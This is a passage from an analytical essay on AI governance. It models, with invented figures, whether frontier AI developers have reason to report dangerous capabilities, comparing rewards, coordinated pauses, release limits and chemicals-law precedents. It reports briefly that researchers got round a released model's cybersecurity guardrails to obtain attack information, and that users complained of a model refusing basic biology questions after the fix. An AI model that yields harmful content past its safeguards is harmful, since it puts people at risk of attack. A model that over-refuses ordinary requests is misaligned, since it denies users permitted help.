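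With no coverage, more generous terms produce a standoff. Suppose R + dP is 300. A needs 250 if B stays silent and 334 if B reports, so each company will report only if it thinks the other won't, and each would rather wait for the other to go first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a similar standoff. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, the firms in its model want to stop developing only if their rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give way.

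### Whether developers would still look for dangers

So far we have assumed that A already knows about the capability. Arnold and Llerena worried that developers might avoid finding out, a problem economists have studied in product safety since the 1980s.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test its product and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if the law makes disclosure mandatory. Without such a law, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller hasn't tested or is hiding bad results. They suspect the worst, so the seller does better to test and publish. Under a disclosure law, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they have less reason to hold its silence against it.

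Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that face different testing costs. Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. With inputs invented for this example, their formula for profits under linear demand gives a firm $100 million if buyers know its product is harmless, $4 million if they know it is harmful, and $36 million if they know nobody has tested it.

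If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests earns (100 + 4)/2 = $52 million on average. Testing is therefore worth 52 − 36 = $16 million.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers can't tell it apart from firms that never tested. Suppose 40 of every 100 firms test and half of those get bad results. The silent group then contains 60 untested firms and 20 with bad results. Buyers know this and are somewhat wary, so each silent firm earns $25 million. A firm that tests earns $100 million if the result is good and $25 million if it is bad, an average of $62.5 million. Before the expense of the tests, testing is therefore worth 62.5 − 25 = $37.5 million. A firm whose tests would cost $30 million will run them only if it is allowed to keep a bad result to itself.

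A duty to disclose therefore gives the public every result, but firms run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, and they find no simple way to tell which. Even a firm that must disclose may test too little, because under linear demand it captures only half the social value of the information.

They mention two ways to avoid this problem. One is strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Buyers then know they will be compensated, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Strict liability is not much help when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. The other is to regulate testing itself. If a government could do that perfectly, it should also require disclosure, but in practice it can require only the tests it knows how to specify. For example, American rules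 make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

Tougher enforcement doesn't solve the problem. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that risks a fine if it conceals what it knows. Stricter enforcement made the firm report less selectively but also search for less information.

The same thing happens to A. A penalty for concealment can't touch a developer that never looked, so dP drops out when A decides whether to test, and the reward has to do all the work. Let a test cost k and have a chance f of finding the capability. If A gets nothing else out of testing, it will test and report only when

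R > C + (1 − s)G + q[(1 − s)G − sC] + k/f

Under full coverage with q = 0.2, a reward of 30 and an expected penalty of 60, A will report anything it has already found, because the reward and penalty total 90, which is more than 80. But A would do better not to test. Reporting a finding leaves it at 30 − 100 = −70, while never testing leaves it at −20, because there is still a 20% chance that B's report brings the restriction. With k = 1 and f = 0.1, the reward alone would have to exceed 80 + 10 = 90 for A to test. A reward that large would also tempt developers to exaggerate what they found.

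If B is likely to report (q = 0.9), the reward has to exceed only 10 + 10 = 20, so 30 is enough. A first-in reward can therefore offset the incentive not to test, but a modest one does so only if coverage is high and A expects its rivals to report. That expectation is fragile, because rivals can report only if they test. With a reward of 30, A stops testing once q falls below 0.8. When one developer tests less, testing becomes less worthwhile for the others.

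Developers have other reasons to test. Their safety frameworks call for it, customers ask about safety, and the staff who run the tests presumably don't want to cause a disaster. The more realistic danger is that developers test in ways unlikely to find much. *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards, and may therefore invest too little in finding hidden capabilities. They can also choose convenient tests. According to *Test Design*, simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide, and a standard higher than the market's would be better for society.

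A required minimum of testing would probably do more good than a bigger reward, because developers could no longer choose not to look for dangerous capabilities. The reward would then mainly encourage developers to go beyond the minimum and test for things the regulator doesn't yet know to ask for.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) also gives some support for rewards over penalties. In its simulated race, developers either take safety precautions or skip them and move faster. If skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast, individual and collective interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range developers choose safety anyway, and below it everyone is better off taking the risk. Within the range, punishing unsafe developers can help, but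 it can also over-regulate them and hold back innovation. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed can avoid this. However, players in this model can see whether the others were safe in the previous round, whereas nobody else can see a finding that a developer keeps to itself.

### What drug companies hide from each other

Polinsky and Shavell assumed that each firm sells a different product. If all firms sold the same one, any disclosure by one firm would affect the others, which they called "a distracting issue". This issue is central for AI developers. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models a similar problem, in which firms hide failed research from their rivals.

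In their model, two firms start on a risky line of research, such as a new type of drug, that would pay well if it worked but may be a dead end. Either firm can quietly switch to a safer, less lucrative line. A firm that discovers a dead end says nothing, because its rival then wastes time on the risky line while the firm has the safer one to itself. The outcome of the risky line is the same for both firms, so the rival could learn everything it needs from the finding. This makes the model an extreme case of correlated discovery.

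Secrecy can be very wasteful even when firms gain almost nothing from it. In an earlier version of the paper, Akcigit and Liu (2013) chose figures for their model to resemble the pharmaceutical industry. Firms in the model spent an average of $499 million on each successful risky drug, compared with $382 million if they shared what they knew. When the safer line had a net return of $1, competition for that dollar caused a loss of $19.3 million, or 12% of the value that full sharing would have produced.

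Akcigit and Liu then design a payment that works much like a first-in reward. Each firm deposits money with a mediator. The first to prove that the risky line is a dead end receives a payment from the other, and the scheme ends. A firm that delays its report keeps the safer line to itself for a while, but it risks having to pay its rival instead of being paid. If the safer line returns $10 million net, the weaker firm needs a payment of $4.7 million to report at once, and the stronger one needs $1.8 million. These payments recover $22 million.

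The incentive to report would be stronger if B had to fund A's reward and vice versa. Silence would then cost A an extra qR, so the reward would be multiplied by 1 + q in the reporting condition. With full coverage, q = 0.2 and no penalty for concealment, the reward A needs would fall from 80 to about 67.

It would be hard to get AI developers to accept such a scheme. The drug companies join voluntarily because each benefits from knowing about the other's dead ends. A report of a dangerous capability gets B restricted, and B, having done nothing wrong, would object to paying for that too. Akcigit and Liu don't claim that their scheme is practical. It relies on firms being able to prove a dead end, but an AI developer can often say only that it can't rule a capability out. The scheme also does nothing to encourage safety testing, because drug companies find dead ends while looking for something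 profitable.

### Hidden progress in AI races

Researchers in 2026 have begun to include a related secret in formal models of AI races, namely how advanced a developer's internal AI systems are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can each develop at any speed from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

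Pacing would mean that both firms move only as fast as safety research. When each can see what the other is doing, the threat that its rival will race in response can deter a firm from speeding up. But rivals may not learn about an internal model until its release. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly moves at full speed will be three months ahead by the time its rival notices. That is about the size of the leads that the top American developers have over one another.

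Invented figures show how much the delay matters. Suppose that a month of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 4% and lowers its rival's by about 2%, that firms discount the future by 3% a month, and that safety research again moves at half speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the following results:

| Monthly risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
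|---|---|
| Below 1% | none, because they race even with a very short delay |
| 1.1% | about 5 months |
| 1.5% | about 31 months |
| 2% or more | any delay |

When the risk is moderate, firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this could be done by an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as the testing group METR that works inside the company and tracks its research. So openness can sometimes be in a developer's interest without any reward, as long as its rival is equally open. However, the gain comes from both firms continuously seeing each other's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include a regulator that restricts a firm because of what it reveals.

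*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: developers discount the future, ignore the share of the danger borne by others, and compete for position. Only the last corresponds to G. Full coverage would remove G from the reporting condition, but a developer that discounts the future heavily would still resent the delay, which is part of C.

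## Restricting every developer equally

An equal restriction applies to both the reporting developer and its rivals. The reporting developer still loses revenue, but in principle its position relative to its rivals stays the same.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development. That September, Amodei (2026) argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

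A restriction can be equal in the sense that the same rule applies to every developer and still change how far ahead the leader is, because developers are at different levels when it takes effect.

### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed proposal dates from 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Coordinated pausing*. Unlike a general moratorium, their pause begins only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The scheme has five steps:

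1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, limits access to those already on the market, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place. Other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
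5. Developers resume work once they reach certain safety thresholds, which may be stricter than the thresholds that triggered the pause.

The third step is what protects the reporter's relative position. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes the rivals pause:

| Version | What makes rivals pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | public pressure | each developer for itself |
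| Pausing agreement | a contract with penalties | the developers together |
| Mutual auditor | each developer's contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models | the auditor |
| Required pausing | the law | a regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least. They think the mutual auditor best balances desirability and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require pausing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something close to a mutual auditor in July 2026. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he wants an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

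The choice of version matters because a developer has to decide whether to report before it knows whether its rivals will pause. In the opening example, reporting cost A $4 billion if the restriction also bound B and $12 billion if it didn't, while staying silent cost A $6 billion. If p is the probability that the restriction will bind B too, A's expected cost of reporting, in billions of dollars, is 4p + 12(1 − p), which is less than 6 only if p is above 75%.

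Voluntary pausing is unlikely to make A that confident. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a law or a commitment, the other developers will want to resume before the developer whose model failed does. Even a contract may not be enough, because a company can break it and pay the penalty. For equal restriction to encourage reports, the rule that binds rivals probably has to be in place before anyone finds a dangerous capability.

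### Which models count as similar

Alaga and Schuett's pause extends to "similar" models. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria for similarity, but say the question needs more research.

These criteria describe how a developer built a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A rival might reach the same capability with a smaller model or a different design and so escape the pause. Another might have to stop work on a model of the same size that lacks the capability. Testing every developer's models for the capability itself would be more accurate, but the regulator would need tests it trusts and access to unreleased models. Each rival would have good reason to argue that its own model is different, and would hold most of the evidence.

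There is also some disagreement over who would benefit from a pause. Alaga and Schuett say that lagging developers might want to trigger one to catch up. Elsewhere they worry that the leaders might trigger one dishonestly to hold their competitors back. Both are possible, because some kinds of pause let followers catch up and others don't.

### Four meanings of "equal"

An equal restriction could take at least four forms:

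- **A ceiling on capability.** No developer may train a model beyond a certain level, but those below it can carry on until they get there. Amodei's November proposals include a conditional ceiling. As Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports, he would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.
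- **A freeze.** Every developer stops where it is, whatever its level.
- **A pause of equal length.** Each developer stops for the same period, starting when its own model reaches the threshold. Amodei has proposed a waiting period that works roughly like this, although it would cover only the use of a new model to improve later ones.
- **A limit on release.** Developers can go on training and using their models internally, but can't sell any model above the threshold. Elon Musk suggested in September that this was the more realistic option. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

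To compare them, suppose developers A, B and C score 100, 90 and 70 on a capability scale, and each gains 5 points a month. A is two months ahead of B and six months ahead of C. A reports a dangerous capability that appears at 95 points, and the regulator imposes a four-month restriction. B could be another American company, and C a Chinese one. For comparison, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an aggregator's account of Amodei's November essay, cites his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

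After four months the three developers stand as follows:

| Restriction | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| On A alone | 100 | 110 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Ceiling at 95 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| Freeze | 100 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Equal-length pause | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| Release limit | 120 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 30 |

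A is already above the ceiling, so it has to stay at 100. B reaches the ceiling of 95 after one month and stops, while C climbs from 70 to 90 without reaching it. When the restriction ends, all three advance at the same speed, so A stays 5 ahead of B and 10 ahead of C.

The equal-length pause gives the same figures at month four, but B is still paused then and C hasn't started its own pause. A resumes at month four. B resumes at month five, when C reaches 95 and pauses until month nine. At month nine, A is at 125, B at 115 and C at 95, so A has regained its leads of 10 over B and 30 over C.

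The release limit doesn't change the capability gaps, but A loses the revenue from a model it can't sell, and its commercial lead shrinks. If A has not yet released anything above 95, then at month four A and B can both sell a model at 95 and C can sell one at 90. Customers would see little difference between the three models, even though A's best model is still well ahead.

### When followers can catch up

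The ceiling holds B back for three of the four months and C for none, so A loses one month of its lead over B and four months of its lead over C. How much this hurts A depends on how much of its competition comes from each. If B accounts for 80%, coverage is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With the previous section's figures, that is exactly the threshold above which the prospect of a rival's report makes A hurry. If B accounts for only 20%, coverage is 0.15, and A is almost as badly off as if the regulator had restricted it alone. So a ceiling protects the reporter fairly well when its serious rivals are close behind.

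Alaga and Schuett's remark about laggards applies best to the ceiling. C gains 20 points on A without doing anything, so it would welcome a report. But C has no dangerous capability of its own, so it could not honestly report one.

The ceiling is easy to defend on safety grounds because it stops only the developers that have reached the dangerous level. The equal-length pause shares this advantage and also gives A its lead back. However, A has to serve its pause first and trust the regulator to impose the same one on B and C months later. Meanwhile, C draws level with B and comes within two months of A, perhaps for long enough to win over some of A's customers.

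The regulator would also find it hard to keep that promise. The purpose of the pause is to find safeguards, and once A has found them, B and C may be able to use them too. Suppose A takes four months to develop its safeguards and then shares them, and each developer can resume as soon as it has them. B, which stopped at month one, resumes at month four after a three-month pause. C reaches 95 at month five, when the safeguards are already available, so it doesn't have to stop. A's leads are then permanently 5 and 10, the same as under the ceiling.

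If the regulator made B and C wait the full four months anyway, they would sit idle for months despite having working safeguards, only so that A keeps its place. A government would probably struggle to defend that for long. A could also keep its safeguards secret, or share them slowly. Alaga and Schuett expect coordinated pausing to make developers share what they know about safety, since a failure at any company stops the others. That seems right before anyone has failed, but once A is partway through its pause, sharing its safeguards would shorten its rivals' pauses and reduce A's lead.

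Even if B and C develop their own safeguards, they could need less time than A did, because they know from A's report what to look for. But if their models are built very differently, A's safeguards may not work on them, and they could need as long as A did.

### Is a freeze fair to developers far behind?

The freeze preserves A's leads exactly, so in theory it gives the reporter the best protection, but C bears much of the burden. At 70 points, C is five months away from the dangerous level, so it would not have reached it during a four-month restriction. Freezing C therefore prevents no danger in this example and only keeps C from catching up, so that A will be willing to report.

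That is a lot to ask of a company that hasn't found or built anything dangerous. C may also be less able to afford it if A and B already earn money from popular products and C was counting on income from its next model.

Outside the United States, the complaint is about countries as well as companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. Freedom Bunker reports a similar complaint about Amodei's November plan from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who said that rules for frontier companies with large legal teams let those companies write the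 rules and shut out competitors.

On the other hand, a freeze is simple because nobody has to decide which models are similar or exactly where each developer stands. Those judgments could be wrong, since tests may underestimate C, or C may be weak in general but strong in the one area that matters, such as finding software flaws.

A regulator could try to compromise by freezing only developers close to the reporter, but any cut-off will favour the developers just below it. Suppose that "similar" means within 15 points of A. The restriction then binds B but not C, and after four months A, B and C stand at 100, 90 and 90. A keeps its lead over B, but C has caught up with B, which would now have the best reason to complain.

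The figures are the same if C is within range but in a country that refuses to take part. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were overblown. They expected pauses to be short, noted that US export controls limited Chinese access to advanced chips, and thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The length of the pause matters more now. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, a four-month pause that they ignored would use up a third to two-thirds of the American lead. Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first.

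### Catching up during a pause

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer makes no progress during a freeze, but its researchers could still test ideas on small models and develop better training methods, then use them all at once when the freeze ends. Alaga and Schuett worry that this could produce a sudden leap in capability and catch regulators off guard.

If every developer saves up the same amount of progress, the gaps between them don't change. But the reporter probably has less time to save up progress than its rivals do, because its own model failed. Alaga and Schuett expect the reporter to do most of the work of containing the model and finding out what went wrong. Safety work takes staff away from other work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its voluntary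 training delay, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Suppose that during the freeze A's researchers work only on safeguards, while B's find improvements worth half their normal progress, or 2.5 points a month. Over four months that adds up to 10 points, so when the freeze ends B rises from 90 to 100 and is level with A. A freeze can therefore erase the reporter's lead over its nearest rival, even if everyone obeys it.

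A could instead come out of the pause with a more capable model as well as a safer one, because some safety methods also improve capability. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power that developers may use for safety research during a pause, and capping how much capability that research may add. The limit on computing power is probably the easiest to enforce, since a regulator can't see what researchers are thinking about. But limits that are too tight would slow down the safety work that the pause is for.

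### How internal use undermines a release limit

A release limit is the easiest of the four to enforce, because anyone can see what a company sells. But it leaves developers free to use the model internally, which may be the model's most valuable use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on governing internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced AI systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

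*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release. A company that uses its best model to write code, design experiments and analyse results can build and sell the next model sooner. The effect already seems large. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

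In the example, suppose that any model above 95 raises its developer's progress from 5 points a month to 7. Under a release limit, A uses its model for all four months and reaches 128. B passes 95 after one month, speeds up and reaches 116, while C reaches only 90. A's lead over B grows from 10 to 12 and its lead over C from 30 to 38.

So A might be happy with a release limit. It loses some revenue for four months but extends its lead, and can sell a much better model when the limit ends. The limit serves the public poorly, because A's model was dangerous at 100 and is now at 128. Internal models also tend to run with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's version could do.

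The law covers internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper looked at four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

- The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, then only a bill, would have no means of enforcement against a system used only inside the company.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use, but leave key terms like "extensively" undefined.
- The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exception for those it develops solely for scientific research.

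All of these depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, because an internal system has no customers to complain about it or outside researchers to test it. Such a system may also change weekly without a formal new version, which makes it hard to say when it crossed a threshold. This would also be a problem for an equal-length pause.

Amodei's waiting period is meant to deal with part of this. According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the law would bar developers for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. In the example, a 90-day wait would put A at 122 after four months instead of 128, and its lead over C would be 32 instead of 38. The wait removes most of A's extra gain during the restriction,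 but A gets the faster pace once the wait ends.

Whether a wait restricts developers equally depends on how the law defines a frontier model. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used those words, A would have to wait when it reached a new level, but B might not have to when it reached the same level later, because the frontier would already have moved. The leader would lose some of its lead each time. To keep developers in the same order, the wait would have to apply to every developer that reaches a given level, even if others reached it first.

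Someone also has to check what the model is doing during the wait. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, which can be hard to tell apart from work on capabilities. A regulator would probably need embedded evaluators to enforce such a rule, and Amodei also proposes these. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see the monitoring data in real time. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally.

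### Does equal restriction reward the reporter?

Under an ideal freeze, A keeps its leads of 10 and 30. It would have had the same leads if it had stayed silent, and it could also have sold its model for those four months. Reporting is still the worse option for A unless something else, such as a penalty for concealment, outweighs the lost sales. Equal restriction removes most of the penalty for reporting but doesn't reward it. B and C also get whatever protection it offers without reporting anything, so it gives no developer a reason to report first.

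Removing the penalty still matters a lot. Anthropic was prepared to wait 14 days by itself, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, if the law binds everyone. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a company gives up nothing by recommending a law that may never pass. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do, objects that even six generations of models with 14-day waits would give the world only 84 more days.

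An equal restriction can still reward the reporter. Suppose B is improving by 10 points a month instead of 5. Without a restriction, B would be at 130 after four months and A at 120. A freeze keeps A 10 points ahead instead of 10 behind, which could easily be worth more to A than four months' revenue. But the freeze would be worth just as much if A's report were false, so a leader about to be overtaken has a reason to exaggerate.

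A may also benefit from a restriction on B because B's models endanger A along with everybody else. A company whose staff are seriously worried about the whole industry might report mainly to slow everyone down. The number of employees who signed the July statement suggests that this motive is not negligible, although signing a statement is much easier than giving up several months' revenue.

Equal restriction also makes a report more disruptive for everyone else. In the example, a freeze stops three companies instead of one, so investors, customers and rivals all have a reason to hope that nobody finds anything. If the finding is wrong, the whole industry loses four months unnecessarily. A regulator will want strong evidence before imposing a freeze, but A often has only weak evidence when it has to decide whether to report. A's confidence that the regulator will act against its rivals may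 therefore fall below the 75% it needed earlier, in which case A will stay silent.

A regulator could avoid this by automatically imposing a short restriction on every developer and extending it only if further tests confirm the danger. OpenAI took twenty-five days to go from "cannot be ruled out" to a firm finding on Astra, so an automatic restriction of about a month would have been long enough in that case.

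## What happened when restrictions fell on one developer or on a whole industry

The most prominent restriction on frontier models in 2026 applied to one company, rather than automatically pausing all developers. In June, the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic three days after the company launched a new model.

### How Fable 5 came off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected government and technology partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it limited the model to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch their own security flaws. (DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, which played a part in what followed.)

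On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide, with guardrails that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Researchers at Amazon then used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack. This led the Commerce Department to order Anthropic on June 12 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day, arguing that such a broad order left it no choice. Its less powerful models stayed available.

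On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added guardrails against the problem Amazon had found. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after three days on sale and nearly three weeks off the market. Some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

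The government has explained little in public. It had not released the order when Just Security, a law and policy journal, published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). An unnamed US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Most of what is known about the reasons comes from Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's account, the government cited national security and was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the issue narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

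Anthropic also contends that any sufficiently capable model, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, could have found the same vulnerability and written an attack for it. If so, the order took two products off the market without removing the danger, since customers could still use Opus 4.8 and every rival model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and settling the matter would take a side-by-side test of the models. The claim also doesn't quite fit the way the dispute ended, because Anthropic agreed to pass some cybersecurity queries from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which adds little safety if Opus 4.8 can do the same work. But both sides may have been partly right, because a flaw that many models can find may still expose a weak safeguard on a much more capable model.

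### What other developers could learn from it

The order bound Anthropic and none of its rivals, so coverage was zero. It also went further than limiting release, because non-citizen staff, presumably including researchers, could no longer use the company's best models and so lost some of AI's help in building the next one.

Developers would also have noticed that the order was hard to predict, because the government had no public standard for judging Fable 5. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of July the government had shown its draft standards to the leading developers but had not published them. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in Congress demanded to know the legal basis for the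 order and that a legal technology firm sued. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

American leniency became widely used only after prosecutors made its terms reliable. A developer that had watched the Fable 5 episode would struggle to predict what would follow a report, how long it would last, or whether it would also apply to other developers.

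However, the episode is little direct evidence of how governments treat developers that come forward, because Anthropic did not report itself. Another company made the finding after the release, and Anthropic disputed its importance. The Commerce Department might have been gentler with a developer that had brought it the same finding and a plan to fix it, or it might have done the same thing. There is also no sign that Anthropic had known about the problem and kept quiet.

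The case does suggest that silence can be risky once a model is on sale. In the earlier calculation, *d* is the chance that the regulator discovers a concealed capability. Fable 5 had been public for three days at most when the government acted on Amazon's finding, so *d* may be quite high for a released model with many expert users. It is probably much lower for a model that only the developer can use.

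### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models at around the same time. Lau and colleagues write that the administration "asked" OpenAI to limit the first release to vetted partners, whereas *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the limited release a "government-mandated preview". A company can in theory refuse a request, but few would have wanted to in the month when the government took Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI released the models more widely in July.

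So OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, could not take full advantage of those weeks. But Anthropic had to withdraw products its customers were already using, while OpenAI only had to delay a wider launch. Neither account links OpenAI's preview to Amazon's finding. Even if the government meant to treat the two companies alike, Anthropic could not have counted on that beforehand.

### How chemicals law extends a restriction to rivals

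The United States has had a more orderly way of dealing with this problem for decades, in its law on new chemicals. A company that wants to make a new chemical has done nothing wrong, but has to notify a regulator that may then restrict it. Without a further step, rivals could later make the same chemical free of those limits. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the process works as follows:

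1. A company that plans to make or import a chemical that is not on the national inventory notifies the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand.
2. The EPA reviews the chemical. If it has too little information to judge the risk, or thinks that the chemical may present an unreasonable one, it issues an order under section 5(e) of the Act. The order might limit how the company uses the chemical, require protective equipment for workers or demand more tests. It binds only the company that submitted the notice.
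3. The company starts production and informs the EPA, which adds the chemical to the inventory. The chemical no longer counts as new, so a rival can make it without submitting a notice and without following the order.
4. To close this gap, the EPA can issue a Significant New Use Rule, which treats any use outside the order's limits as a significant new use. Any company that plans such a use must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance and wait for its own review.

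Under the rule, a rival can still ask to go beyond the limits but must go through a review before exceeding them, as the original company did. The rule therefore does not simply extend the order to everyone else.

The EPA generally follows a section 5(e) order with a rule of this kind, but it doesn't have to. Since 2016 the Act has given it 90 days after an order to consider whether to extend the limits. It must then either begin writing a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. The whole process can take months to years, since the EPA normally has to propose the rule, invite comments and respond to them.

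This delay puts the first company at a disadvantage only between steps 3 and 4, because until the chemical goes on the inventory, a rival that wants to make it has to submit its own notice and will probably receive a similar order. The EPA sets a cut-off date, typically when it makes the proposed rule public, so that rivals can't avoid the rule by rushing into production before it is final. But the rule can't cover a use that was already under way before that date, because that use isn't new.

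An AI regulator could copy several of these features by making it normal to extend a restriction, publicly explaining any decision not to extend one, and fixing the cut-off date at the moment of the report. But it would have to act much faster. Suppose the regulator restricts developer A for four months and, after a delay, extends the restriction to B, A's only serious rival. If both restrictions end together, coverage is the fraction of the four months during which B is also restricted. With the figures used earlier, coverage had to exceed 0.6 before the prospect of a rival's report made A hurry, so the extension would have to arrive within 1.6 months, or about seven weeks. If the regulator spent 90 days deciding whether to extend the restriction, coverage could be no more than about 0.25.

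Chemicals are also easier to match than AI models. A chemist can confirm that two companies are making the same molecule, but two AI models never match so exactly. B may also have trained its model by the time A reports, and chemicals law is most lenient toward rivals that have already started making the substance.

### Why developers can't simply agree to pause

In principle, developers could avoid the delay by agreeing in advance that they will all stop if any one of them finds a dangerous capability. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that such an agreement could violate antitrust law, the same body of law that gave rise to leniency.

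Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. If developers agree to stop developing and releasing products, a court could easily see that as a limit on output.

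Felstead examines Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing and finds that the risk rises with the level of commitment. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each developer decides for itself, without an agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Having each developer contract separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

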